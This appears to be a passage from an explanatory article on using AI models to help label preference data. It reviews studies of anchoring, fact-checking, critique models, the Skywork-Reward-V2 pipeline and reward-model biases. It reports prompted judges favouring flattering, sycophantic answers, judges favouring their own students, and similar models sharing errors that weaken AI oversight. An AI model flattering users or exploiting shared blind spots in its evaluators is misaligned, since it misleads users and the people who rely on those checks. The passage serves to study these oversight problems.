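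measured agreement = a + (1 − a) × s

Assisted labels alone are not enough to separate a from s, so a reported 80% agreement could come from a good judge or a persuasive one.

Labellers also agree with each other more when they all see the same suggestion. A developer who treats such agreement as a sign of quality would prefer the highlighted labels, on which all five people agreed far more often. Comparing the judge with a second model would not solve the problem either. Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4's and Llama's labels resembled each other more than either resembled the crowd's. Llama's F1 score was 0.62 when GPT-4's labels were the reference and 0.44 when unassisted people's were.

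### Sending uncertain items to people

Researchers can verify the answers in fact-checking, so it allows a more direct test of when human help is worthwhile. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind studied 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority vote became the gold label. The paper does not mention showing these fact-checkers any model suggestions.

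The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro fine-tuned for the task. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, assessed each claim and gave an overall verdict. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded runs with formatting faults, which left 33 on average. The most common verdict became the AI's label, and the share of runs that gave it became the AI's confidence. For example, if 20 of 33 runs gave the verdict "accurate" and the rest did not, the confidence was 0.61.

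They then used the AI's label when its confidence was above 0.62, and otherwise the majority vote of crowdworkers, who had no AI assistance at this stage.

| Labels used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Individual crowdworkers | 75.1% |
| Majority of crowdworkers | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with the crowd deciding low-confidence items | 89.3% |

The combination beat the AI even though the crowd was less accurate overall, because the crowd was better on the sentences it received. The size of the gain follows from

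gain = share of items sent to people × (people's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them)

The crowd was right on 71.3% of the 280 low-confidence sentences and the AI on 60.5%, a difference of 10.8 points. These sentences were 14.6% of the total, so sending them to the crowd raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 points (0.146 × 10.8). On the other 1,638 sentences, the overall figures imply that the AI was about 92% accurate and the crowd about 82%, so sending those to the crowd as well would have made the labels worse.

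The method can't correct mistakes that the AI makes with high confidence. Of the AI's roughly 236 errors, about 125 were on sentences above the threshold, where its label was final. Even if people had labelled all 280 uncertain sentences correctly, overall accuracy would have reached only about 93.5%.

Jain and colleagues also chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to report the result, so 89.3% may be slightly too high. A range of thresholds below 0.74 improved on the AI alone, so the gain is less likely to have depended on one lucky choice. The appendix gives the crowd's majority accuracy as 84.7% instead of 80.6%, with no explanation for the difference, but the AI was more accurate than either figure.

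### What to show with an uncertain item

Since the AI had already researched each sentence, Jain and colleagues could test how much of its work to show people. They ran ten experiments in parallel with separate groups of crowdworkers, averaging 72 people each. One group had no help. The others saw combinations of the AI's search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, or two opposing debate-style cases. The interface warned people in several places that the information might mislead them.

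The next table divides the 280 uncertain sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right. It gives individual labellers' accuracy where the study's text reports it, and otherwise the direction of any significant change from the group without help. "Evidence" means selected quotations together with the search results.

| What people saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
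| Search results | no clear change | no clear change |
| Evidence | 79.3% (better) | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Evidence and reasoning | better | no clear change |
| Verdict | better | no clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | better | worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% (better) | worse |
| The same, with confidence | 84% (better) | worse |
| Two opposing cases | no clear change | no clear change |

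People who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict together did best when the AI was right. But their overall accuracy was only 69.8%, which implies that they were right on about 45% of the sentences where the AI was wrong, compared with 61.5% for people working alone. The help raised accuracy by about 15 points on the 60.5% of sentences where the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 points on the rest. The net gain of little more than two points was not statistically significant.

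Showing people quoted evidence without the AI's reasoning or verdict raised overall accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3%. People could use the quotations without accepting or rejecting a conclusion, and a quotation may still be useful when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Search results alone did not help, so selecting relevant quotations seems to have mattered. Showing the opposing cases avoided over-reliance, but people also did not benefit when the AI was right. Jain and colleagues point out that this version had twice as much text as any other, and some people may have stopped reading.

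These results depend on which sentences people receive. The AI was right about 92% of the time on the high-confidence sentences, so if people reacted to its verdicts in the same way there, the full display would help them much more than it misled them. But those sentences hardly need a person, because the AI's label is already good. Sending people only the uncertain items means sending the ones on which a verdict is most likely to mislead them.

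The harm from showing verdicts with reasoning is better established than the benefit from showing evidence. A harm that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.001). The p-value for the benefit was 0.023, but the study compared nine forms of help with the same baseline. If none of them had any effect, the chance of at least one result that strong could be as high as one in five.

Jain and colleagues offered some labellers double pay if they reached 80% accuracy, but people who saw verdicts with reasoning still over-relied on them. Every form of assistance also made people slower, though assisted labellers had to answer an extra question about how helpful the assistance was, as in the experiment with community conversations.

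### What changed as labellers gained practice

The separate groups produced too few ratings per sentence for a reliable majority vote, so Jain and colleagues ran another experiment with evidence alone. The crowd's majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, up from 71.3% in the first, unassisted experiment. Using the crowd's labels from this experiment for the uncertain sentences and the AI's labels for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, the best result in the study.

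This improvement may not be due entirely to the evidence. The new experiment was open to everyone who had taken part before, and it had no unassisted group for comparison. Later experiments suggest that practice made a large difference. The accuracy of individual labellers without help on the full set rose from 75.1% in the first experiment to 82.7% in the last round. They had also been able to practise on other teams' fact-checking tasks.

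In that last round, assistance no longer helped. The table gives the accuracy of the combined labels, with the crowd's majority vote again deciding the 280 uncertain sentences.

| What practised labellers saw | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 90.3% |
| Evidence | 90.5% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 89.3% |
| The same, with confidence | 88.9% |

Individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences fell significantly, from 74.1% without help to 70.0% with everything shown, possibly because practised labellers could find the evidence themselves, so the assistance added less and could still mislead them. Sending uncertain sentences to people still helped, since all four combinations beat the AI's 87.7%. A developer who tests an interface on new labellers would therefore need to test it again once they have experience, and keep some of them unassisted for comparison.

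### Uncertain preference pairs

Sending items to people helps only if people are more accurate on them than the AI. The preference pairs that a model is uncertain about may also be the ones people disagree on. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) tests this on a small scale with pairs of grammatical corrections. Language models cast three votes on each pair, and four people then judged 50 pairs with unanimous votes and 50 with split votes.

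Where people reached a consensus, the models' label matched it on 77.4% of the pairs on which the models were unanimous and 57.9% of those on which they split. A split vote among the models was therefore a useful warning that their label was less likely to match the human consensus. But the percentages also imply that people reached a consensus on only 19 of the 50 split pairs, compared with 31 of the unanimous ones, so a developer who sent the split pairs to people would often get a divided answer.

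If 55% of people prefer response A, a single labeller will choose A 55% of the time, and the majority of five labellers will favour A only 59% of the time. Recording the split or adding the missing context may be more useful than paying for another vote. In the fact-checking study, by contrast, extra ratings helped because the raters were all trying to find the same answer.

Confidence can come from sources other than repeated votes. The length of a conformal set is one, and a reward model's scores are another. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, first have a language model label every pair and then train a reward model on those labels. For each pair they calculate

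gap = score of the response labelled better − score of the other response

A large positive gap suggests that the label fits the patterns in the rest of the data. A gap near zero means the reward model scores the two responses about the same, and a strongly negative gap means its scores contradict the label. If labels with gaps above 2 look reliable, the method keeps them, reverses labels with gaps below −2 without asking anyone, and sends pairs to human labellers in order of increasing gap, starting at −2. It then retrains the reward model on the corrected labels and the ones that look reliable, and repeats the process.

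Xu and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations with an assistant, and TL;DR, a collection of summaries. They report that it matched the quality of full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human labels. It has the same weakness as the fact-checking AI. If the language model makes the same mistake throughout the data, the reward model can learn the mistake and give those labels large positive gaps. To guard against this, people check a sample of the labels that look most reliable, amounting to less than 0.1% of the data. This check could reveal that the language model has misunderstood the task, but would probably miss a consistent error on one kind of prompt.

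A more recent experiment suggests that choosing the right pairs matters less than having some human labels to learn from. *AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) used a small set of human-checked pairs to predict when a judge's label disagrees with people, then reversed the labels that seemed wrong. On coding questions, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human preferences from 63.55% to 66.88% when the method chose which pairs people checked, and to 66.35% when the pairs were chosen at random. Random selection therefore achieved 2.80 of the 3.33 points gained. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, about 100 human-checked pairs out of 2,949 raised agreement from 63.9% to 67.2%.

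Human labels can also improve a model's later proposals. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives models similar human-labelled pairs as examples before they judge new ones. Anchoring is then less of a concern if people made the original labels without seeing the models' answers.

### Critiques written by models

A critique falls somewhere between evidence and a verdict, because it can point to a fault for the labeller to check but also makes a case against the response. In the best-known early test, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to find faults in code written by ChatGPT. The contractors who worked with it came from the pool that labelled ChatGPT's training data and had a median of five years' Python experience. They spent around fifty minutes reviewing each answer.

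Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one, so that the locations of the faults were known. CriticGPT caught far more of these bugs than other contractors did, but it also reported nonexistent bugs and made trivial complaints more often than people did. When contractors started from a critique by CriticGPT, they often deleted some of its comments and less often added their own. The resulting critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's, with fewer false or trivial complaints, and were more thorough than those people wrote alone.

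McAleese and colleagues also tested a simpler version of CriticGPT that wrote a single critique instead of searching for the best of many. They ran it on ChatGPT training data that a first labeller had rated "flawless". When a critique identified a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers who rechecked "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

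The difference between 24% and 6% could have causes other than critiques helping people see faults. The critic had selected the answers it found fault with, so that group probably contained more bad answers. Some reviewers may also have accepted an exaggerated complaint. Showing the same answers to other reviewers without the critiques would have separated these effects. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may introduce new consistent biases into the labels, and they did not test whether catching more bugs led to better models after training.

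*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) later tested whether people could judge critiques correctly, using questions with known answers, including maths questions from China's university entrance exam. Qwen2.5-7B answered 46.09% of the maths questions correctly. People who critiqued its answers reached the right conclusion 53.12% of the time, and people who critiqued the model's critiques reached it 56.25% of the time. On the other tasks, people were also more accurate than the AI output they reviewed, even though they were worse than the AI at answering the questions from scratch. This supports using critiques on tasks with a correct answer, but Qwen2.5-7B is weak by current standards, and a stronger model might make mistakes that are harder to spot.

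For matters of judgement, the later evidence is thin. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) includes a pilot in which four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The ratings may have converged because everyone read the same list of faults, but with four people and one paper, chance is also a reasonable explanation. If a shared critique does have this effect on preference labels, it would remove disagreement from the data without resolving it.

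### Designing the labelling screen

One of the two main studies asked people to assign themes to conversations, and the other asked them to check facts. Neither used ordinary preference pairs, so a developer who wants people to label the pizza pair with help from a strong model has to infer part of the design.

The developer can ask labellers for a judgement before showing them any suggestion. *WhoSaidIt* uses this order to keep the human judgements independent. Jain and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues as evidence that requiring a first decision can reduce over-reliance, but neither main study tested this. For the pizza pair, the first answer would serve as the gold label, and the developer would store any later revision separately as an assisted label. The software should keep the first answer unchanged, because labellers may not notice if it is altered. *Aligning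 to Illusions* (2026) reports that labellers did not detect when their recorded preferences were swapped.

Labellers should see evidence before a verdict, or instead of one. The fact-checking study tested evidence without a verdict, but not evidence followed by one. For the pizza pair, a proposer could supply a source on Sam Panopoulos without saying that response A is better. It would also need to look for figures on pizzeria sales, since evidence for only one response could steer the labeller almost as much as a verdict. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that showing the model's confidence or alternative ideas might reduce anchoring. But in the fact-checking study, people over-relied on verdicts even when they could see that the AI was unsure. Showing opposing cases reduced this over-reliance but did not make people more accurate.

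Labellers should also be free to give an answer that the proposer did not list, so that they can correct omissions. This freedom does not remove anchoring, since the people labelling conversations could choose any theme and still moved strongly towards GPT-4's suggestions. Neither main study compared open and restricted lists, but in Straitouri and Rodriguez's image-labelling experiment, restricting people to a good shortlist improved accuracy. That result is hard to apply to the pizza pair, because no shortlist of verdicts is correct for every purpose. Labellers who must choose between A and B have to guess the purpose. If they can instead answer "it depends on what the essay is for", the developer learns that the pair needs context.

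## A complete pipeline: model-written attributes, human checks and automatic scaling

Most of the studies so far tested one step on a few hundred or a few thousand pairs. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), researchers at Skywork AI combined several of these steps in one pipeline and ran it on 40 million pairs, a collection called SynPref-40M. They gathered existing pairs from more than 40 public sources rather than writing new responses. Each pair had a label from a person or, far more often, from a model, and the researchers tried to find out which labels to trust. They then used the pairs they kept to train reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

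The pizza pair can stand in for one of the 40 million. Suppose it arrives with the label "A is better".

### Five attributes for each pair

A model first writes five attributes for the pair. The entries in the last column are invented.

| Attribute | What it records | Possible entry for the pizza pair |
|---|---|---|
| Task category | The kind of request | Persuasive writing |
| Objectivity | Whether the choice is a matter of fact or of taste | Subjective |
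| Controversiality | How much people are likely to disagree | Medium |
| Desired qualities | What the user wants from a good response | Five paragraphs, a clear argument, supported claims |
| Guideline | How to decide this particular pair | Prefer the response whose claims a reader could check |

The first three help the team cover many kinds of pairs. The last two work like the proposed criteria in earlier sections. This guideline would favour A. They also carry the same risk of merely justifying the old label, because the model has that label and both responses when it writes them.

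Several models wrote attributes, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, o4-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. People checked a random sample of 500 items and found the category correct in 96.2%, the controversiality in 90.6% and the objectivity in 87.4%. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the desired qualities 4.52 on average and the guideline 4.03. The guideline's lower rating matters because the guideline affects the label most directly, though 4.03 is still a good score.

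### How people make the gold labels

A person then reads the pair and its attributes, corrects the attributes where necessary and gives the final label. The gold labels therefore come from people who have seen a model's suggestions. Labellers must check facts with a search engine and have a model run any code. They may also consult models such as GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but must make the decision themselves.

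For pairs marked as objective, the team also had models judge in advance whether each response was correct. This saved labellers from asking a model themselves, but this kind of help is the most likely to cause anchoring. The team still counts the result as human annotation.

Labellers prioritised objective pairs with little controversy and discarded any pair they could not decide. They would have reached the pizza pair late and might well have dropped it. Late in the project, the researchers concluded that it might be more useful to have models describe how the two responses differ and to use those descriptions to choose pairs for people. Doing this for millions of pairs would have cost too much.

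### Searching for the reward model's mistakes

The first stage repeats a loop eight times. In each round, the team trains a reward model on silver labels, which models produced using human examples, and tests it on gold labels. Suppose the pizza pair is still in the data, with a gold label of A. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the reward model's scores into the probability p that A is better. If A scores 0.85 more than B, p is about 0.70.

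This probability determines how many similar pairs the team fetches from the pool that nobody has yet checked:

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5

k = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

| Probability given to the gold label | Calculation | Pairs fetched |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (wrong) | fixed at 8 | 8 |
| 0.51 | 8 × 0.49 = 3.92 | 4 |
| 0.70 | 8 × 0.30 = 2.4 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 8 × 0.05 = 0.4 | 1 |

The rule fetches more pairs for errors but still covers the pairs the model got right. If the reward model is wrong on 25 of 100 gold pairs and right on the other 75 with a probability of 0.7, the team fetches 200 pairs resembling the errors and 225 resembling the correct answers, before removing duplicates. The quarter of gold pairs that the model got wrong therefore accounts for nearly half of the new pairs.

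To measure similarity, the team converts the conversation and its attributes, but not the responses, into a list of numbers and looks for nearby lists. For the pizza pair, the search might return other requests for short persuasive essays, or pairs with a similar guideline.

For each fetched pair, the team runs a second search to find up to eight similar gold pairs. It shows these to several strong models as guidance, along with their human labels and corrected attributes. The models also receive the human labellers' instructions, without the parts about tools the models lack. The team randomises the order of the two responses, has each model answer several times, combines each model's answers into one, and then merges the results across models. The team can therefore use the pizza pair first to expose a mistake and later to show the models how a person decided a similar case.

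In this step, models both write the attributes and make the final choice. People influence the silver labels only through their instructions and examples. The new silver labels go into the next round's training data, and new human labels go into the gold set. The first stage ends with roughly a million pairs.

### From 40 million pairs to 26 million

No person labels anything in the second stage. Two reward models do most of the sorting: the best one from the loop, which was trained on silver labels, and the gold reward model, which was trained only on pairs that people had verified.

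If the best reward model agrees with a pair's old label, the pair skips relabelling. Otherwise, language models judge it again. The pair stays in the data if the gold reward model agrees with the old label and either the best reward model or the language models do too. Suppose a pair like the pizza one has the old label A. If the gold reward model and the language models choose A but the best reward model chooses B, the pair stays. If the gold reward model chooses B, the pair is removed, whatever the others choose.

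About 26 million pairs passed. *Human-AI Curation Synergy*, the version of the paper presented at the ICLR conference, gives the same totals. The team then had people judge samples of the pairs that different filters would keep or reverse. The table shows the percentage of decisions the judges agreed with.

| Filter | Keeping the label | Reversing the label |
|---|---|---|
| Two older Skywork reward models together | 71 | 60 |
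| Best reward model from the loop | 78 | 79 |
| Gold reward model | 84 | 88 |
| Best and gold reward models together | 86 | 92 |

The gold reward model did almost as well alone as in combination, so most of the filter's accuracy probably comes from the human-verified pairs. If people disagree with 14% of the 26 million kept labels, that is about 3.6 million labels, although some of this will be ordinary disagreement between people rather than errors in the labels. The paper gives no sample sizes for the check.

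The team also tried reversing the labels on the other 14 million pairs and training on all 40 million. This experimental model averaged 88.6% on seven reward-model benchmarks, compared with 85.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on only the 26 million. But the researchers did not examine the reversed pairs thoroughly, and they caution that not every discarded pair was wrong. Reversing the pizza pair's label would replace one defensible label with another and still leave out the purpose of the essay. The team also reports, without figures, that reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences in early trials tended to pick up irrelevant features such as formatting.

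### What the human labels add

The team could not feasibly repeat the whole pipeline with parts removed, so it ran most of these tests, called ablations, on the first round only. Curation by models alone raised average accuracy on reward-model benchmarks by 0.1 points, which the team regards as possible noise. With human curation, average accuracy was 2.3 points above that of the starting model. Showing the labelling models similar human-labelled pairs added 0.9 points compared with letting them label without examples.

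The 0.1 may reflect the particular models more than the idea of labelling by model. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the labellers in the early rounds, averaged about 71% on the benchmarks themselves, and the starting reward model already scored 71.0%, so their labels could add little. All the models that the team used during the project, including later and stronger ones, reached 86.0% when they voted as a single judge. The researchers acknowledge that weak judges may explain the result, and that they could not afford to run the newest reasoning models on the whole collection. The models of late 2026 may add more.

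A longer comparison covers all eight rounds on an early version of the data.

| How the labels were checked | Kept pairs only | Kept and reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 72.2 | – |
| By models, without human guidance | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| By the human-guided method | 79.0 | 83.0 |

The team emphasises the gap of eight to nine points in the last column. On kept pairs alone, the gap is 4.8 points. The rest comes from reversing labels, which added 4.0 points with human guidance and only 0.3 without it. A developer without a good gold set would therefore have little reason to reverse labels. The comparison may understate the value of human labels, because the model-only version started from the same pairs as the full method, and the search that gathered them relied on gold labels.

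Another first-round test separated the kinds of help that labellers received. The same people worked on three similar subsets of the data, with a different amount of help on each.

| Help for the labellers | Reward model score | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and two responses only | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| With model-written attributes | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Full protocol, with search and models as tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

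Before anyone labelled them, the subsets had produced reward models whose scores differed by up to 0.6 points, so a gain of 0.4 could be noise. The extra 0.7 points from the attributes are hardly clearer, but the further 2.1 from the full protocol are much more convincing. The written proposals seem to have helped less than being able to look things up and test them, though the protocol also included more detailed instructions.

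### Agreement with the gold labels

In one test, the team relabelled its gold pairs using four methods. The table shows the percentage of new labels that matched the originals.

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 75 | 63 |
| People without model tools | 81 | 76 |
| Models with human curation | 87 | 77 |
| The same, with retrieved human-labelled examples | 93 | 84 |

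Both columns measure agreement with the original human label. One covers "objective" pairs, whose labels are uncontroversial, and the other covers "subjective" pairs, whose labels people might dispute. Neither measures agreement with an independently established answer, so a score of 81% doesn't mean that unaided people were wrong on 19% of the objective pairs.

The team concludes that its full method outperforms both people and models working alone. But the people who made the gold labels had model-written guidelines, could consult models, and sometimes saw a model's verdict. The test therefore measures how well people without model tools reproduce labels made with them. This favours the guided models, which receive the same kind of guideline and see how the same group of labellers decided similar pairs. The paper also does not mention excluding other pairs with the same prompt from those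 examples, and including them could have made some answers easy to copy.

Errors in the gold labels could make the less accurate method score higher. For example, the gold labels might be right on 85 of 100 objective pairs. The full method disagrees with them on 7 pairs. If it is right on 2 of those, it is right on 82 pairs overall (85 + 2 − 5). Unaided people disagree with the gold labels on 19 pairs. If they are right on 12 of those, they are right on 90 overall (85 + 12 − 7). Agreement with the gold labels would still be 93% for the full method and 81% for the people.

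This is unlikely for questions about code or mathematics. The gold labellers could have a program run or a claim checked, so someone who disagreed with them without checking was probably wrong more often than not. The gap between 93% and 81% on objective pairs therefore probably includes some real improvement. The gap between 84% and 76% on subjective pairs is harder to accept as an improvement. If the guideline specifies that checkable claims should win, everyone who follows it will tend to choose response A, and their agreement doesn't show whether the person who wanted the essay would have chosen it.

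Results outside the gold set suggest that the labels are useful as training data. The full protocol produced a better reward model than unaided labelling did, as measured on benchmarks the team had not labelled. The finished 8-billion-parameter model also matched 77.3% of a set of votes by Chatbot Arena users, who had not seen the attributes, while GPT-4o matched 67.7%. However, these results cannot show how much of the agreement in the table comes from shared guidance.

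The paper's limitations section acknowledges part of the problem. It says that labellers had to follow the attributes and guidelines instead of giving their own preference, which made the labels more consistent but may have excluded minority views. It does not discuss how this affects the agreement figures. To settle the matter, the team would need gold labels from people who could search for facts but saw nothing written by a model.

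### The labour behind the gold labels

Fewer than 20 trained labellers, including some of the paper's authors, who were unpaid, did the human work over about nine months. Labelling a pair took ten seconds to five minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. The group averaged 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week.

At that rate, nine months would yield roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels. Elsewhere the paper gives the number of fully human-verified pairs as "fewer than 500K". That is consistent with this range, but 500,000 is probably far too high as an estimate, because that many labels would have taken three to five years. A gold set of about 100,000 pairs would have cost between $10,000 and $70,000 and made up about 0.4% of the 26 million pairs.

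For other developers, the researchers suggest estimating the total cost as

cost = price of a gold label × gold pairs + price of a silver label × silver pairs + price of filtering × second-stage pairs

Their example assumes a budget of $50,000 and prices of $0.50 per gold label, $0.05 per silver label and $0.01 per second-stage pair. They propose spending $25,000 on 50,000 gold labels and the rest on 500,000 silver labels and several million second-stage pairs. But the silver labels alone would use up the remaining $25,000. The budget could instead cover 50,000 gold labels, 250,000 silver labels and 1.25 million second-stage pairs.

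Even that may be more data than a developer needs. In one training run, an 8-billion-parameter model outperformed the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters, after training on only about 290,000 curated pairs. But those pairs had already been through the filters, so anyone trying to repeat the result would first have to pay for a gold set.

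## Systematic errors that choosing does not remove

Skywork kept a label in its data only if several models agreed on it. Requiring agreement catches mistakes that only some models make, but it misses the mistakes they all share and makes those wrong labels look reliable.

### Scattered and concentrated errors

Suppose a judge labels 10,000 pairs and gets 2,000 wrong. If the errors are random, about 80% of the labels are right for every kind of pair. A reward model trained on these labels will still score the better response higher, but the difference will be too small where everyone would prefer that response, because four-to-one labels imply a score difference of only ln 4, or about 1.4.

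Now suppose that all 2,000 errors fall among 2,500 pairs whose shorter response is better. The judge's overall accuracy is still 80%, but it is wrong on four out of five of these pairs. A reward model that can recognise such pairs will learn the same difference of 1.4 in favour of the worse response.

Asking the same judge repeatedly and taking the majority vote helps only with scattered errors. If each of five independent votes is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time, but on pairs where each vote is right only 20% of the time, the majority is right only 6% of the time. Labelling more pairs doesn't help either, since 100,000 pairs from this judge would contain 20,000 errors of the same kind. To find the problem, a developer has to suspect a particular bias in advance and calculate accuracy separately for the kinds of pair it would affect.

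### Length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five suspected sources of error: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and vagueness (making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). Ordinary pairs of answers differ in several of these ways at once, so the researchers made pairs that differed mainly in one. GPT-4o answered a question, rewrote the answer to add the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both.

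For each feature, three people judged 100 pairs, seeing only the question and the two responses. Crowdworkers judged four of the features, and the researchers judged vagueness because the questions were about language-technology research. They compared the majority human judgment with the judgments of four reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on an earlier Skywork collection, and three prompted judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

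The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs on average, and on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. They chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. They chose lists in 89.5% of pairs, but people chose them about as often, and the two disagreed on only 12.6% of those pairs. The reward models did not choose the flattering version more often than people did, but the prompted judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

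Some of this disagreement comes from inconsistency among the human labellers. The published agreement rates imply that all three people chose the same response on only about 16% of the length pairs that had a majority, compared with 57% of the vagueness pairs. But the people who labelled the vagueness pairs knew what the study was about and may have recognised which response was meant to be vague.

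To look for the source of these biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the pairs used to train the reward models. The label favoured the list 65.5% of the time when only one response was a list, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it. On the rewritten pairs, having more of a feature correlated on average at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models'. A slight bias in the labels may therefore have become a strong one in the models. For length, vagueness and sycophancy, though, the preferences in the training labels were similar to people's preferences on the rewritten pairs, so the labels alone don't explain those biases. Training a new reward model on balanced data would have been a more direct test.

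The researchers used the same idea to repair the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither response had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response. They then trained the models further on 500 to 1,000 of these new pairs per feature, sometimes mixed with ordinary pairs. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Feature | How often reward models chose it | Disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
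|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change on a general benchmark. But the improvement is clear only for vagueness and jargon. The response with the added feature loses in every new pair, so the model learns to treat the feature as a bad sign. This rule is also systematic, and it was wrong for lists, which people liked.

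### Judges that favour their relatives

Models also tend to favour text they wrote themselves. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that a judge also favours models trained on its output, so having a different model do the judging may not remove the bias. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the resulting models against one another on two benchmarks.

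If one student is simply better, both teachers should prefer it. Leakage appears when each teacher favours its own student, and the study measures it as follows:

leakage score = average over the two students of (own − mean) / mean

Here "own" is the student's win rate when its own teacher judges, and "mean" is the average of its win rates under both teachers. If each teacher gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other student 40%, the score is (60 − 50) / 50 = 20%.

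With GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers, the leakage score was 23.6% for the Mistral students and 27.9% for the Qwen students. With Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% and 21.9%. With GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero (−0.1% and 1.7%), so leakage depends on which models are involved. For the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, the researchers also varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data.

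| Relation between the writer of the data and the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers, then given new prompts | 22.3% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers, then given the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Different models in the same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

These students were trained to copy whole answers. When the large models instead labelled pairs of existing responses and the students trained on those labels with direct preference optimisation, the score was only 5.2%. This setup is closer to how developers use preference labels, and the result suggests that a label transfers much less of the judge's preferences than a full answer does.

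The judges did not seem to favour their students by recognising them, since they did little better than guessing when asked to identify their students' answers. But a small classifier could tell the three students' answers apart 82.4% of the time, so the answers contained traces of their origin. Having another model rewrite the answers to remove their style lowered the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was stronger on subjective questions than on mathematical ones.

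Rewriting looked less useful in a second test, which compared GPT-4's judgements with human labels. The test measured bias as the rate of errors in favour of models trained on GPT-4's output minus the rate of errors against them. The difference was 17.8 points at first, 18.7 after paraphrasing, and 18.3 when the judge was instructed to avoid the bias. Adjusting the judge's scores with a held-out set reduced it the most, to 7.3.

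### Judges that make the same mistakes

A judge from another developer may still share the first judge's blind spots. To measure this, a developer has to allow for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. Two judges that are each right on 90% of pairs, with independent errors, will be both right or both wrong on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A standard measure is the share of the remaining room for agreement that they fill:

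similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If both judges are wrong on the same 6 pairs in 100, they agree on 92%, and their similarity is 0.10 / 0.18 = 0.56. Independent judges score 0. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) extended the measure to use the models' probabilities and to distinguish between different wrong answers.

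In one study, nine judge models marked 39 models' free-text answers to difficult exam questions without seeing the correct solutions. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B, although the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and Llama scored 51%. Across all nine judges, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the marks it received averaged 0.84. Much of this is because better models are both more accurate and more similar to the judge. After controlling for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65.

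Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of about the same ability from different developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, and the results are correlations. But if the trend has continued, combining the strongest available models would remove fewer errors than you would expect from their separate accuracies.

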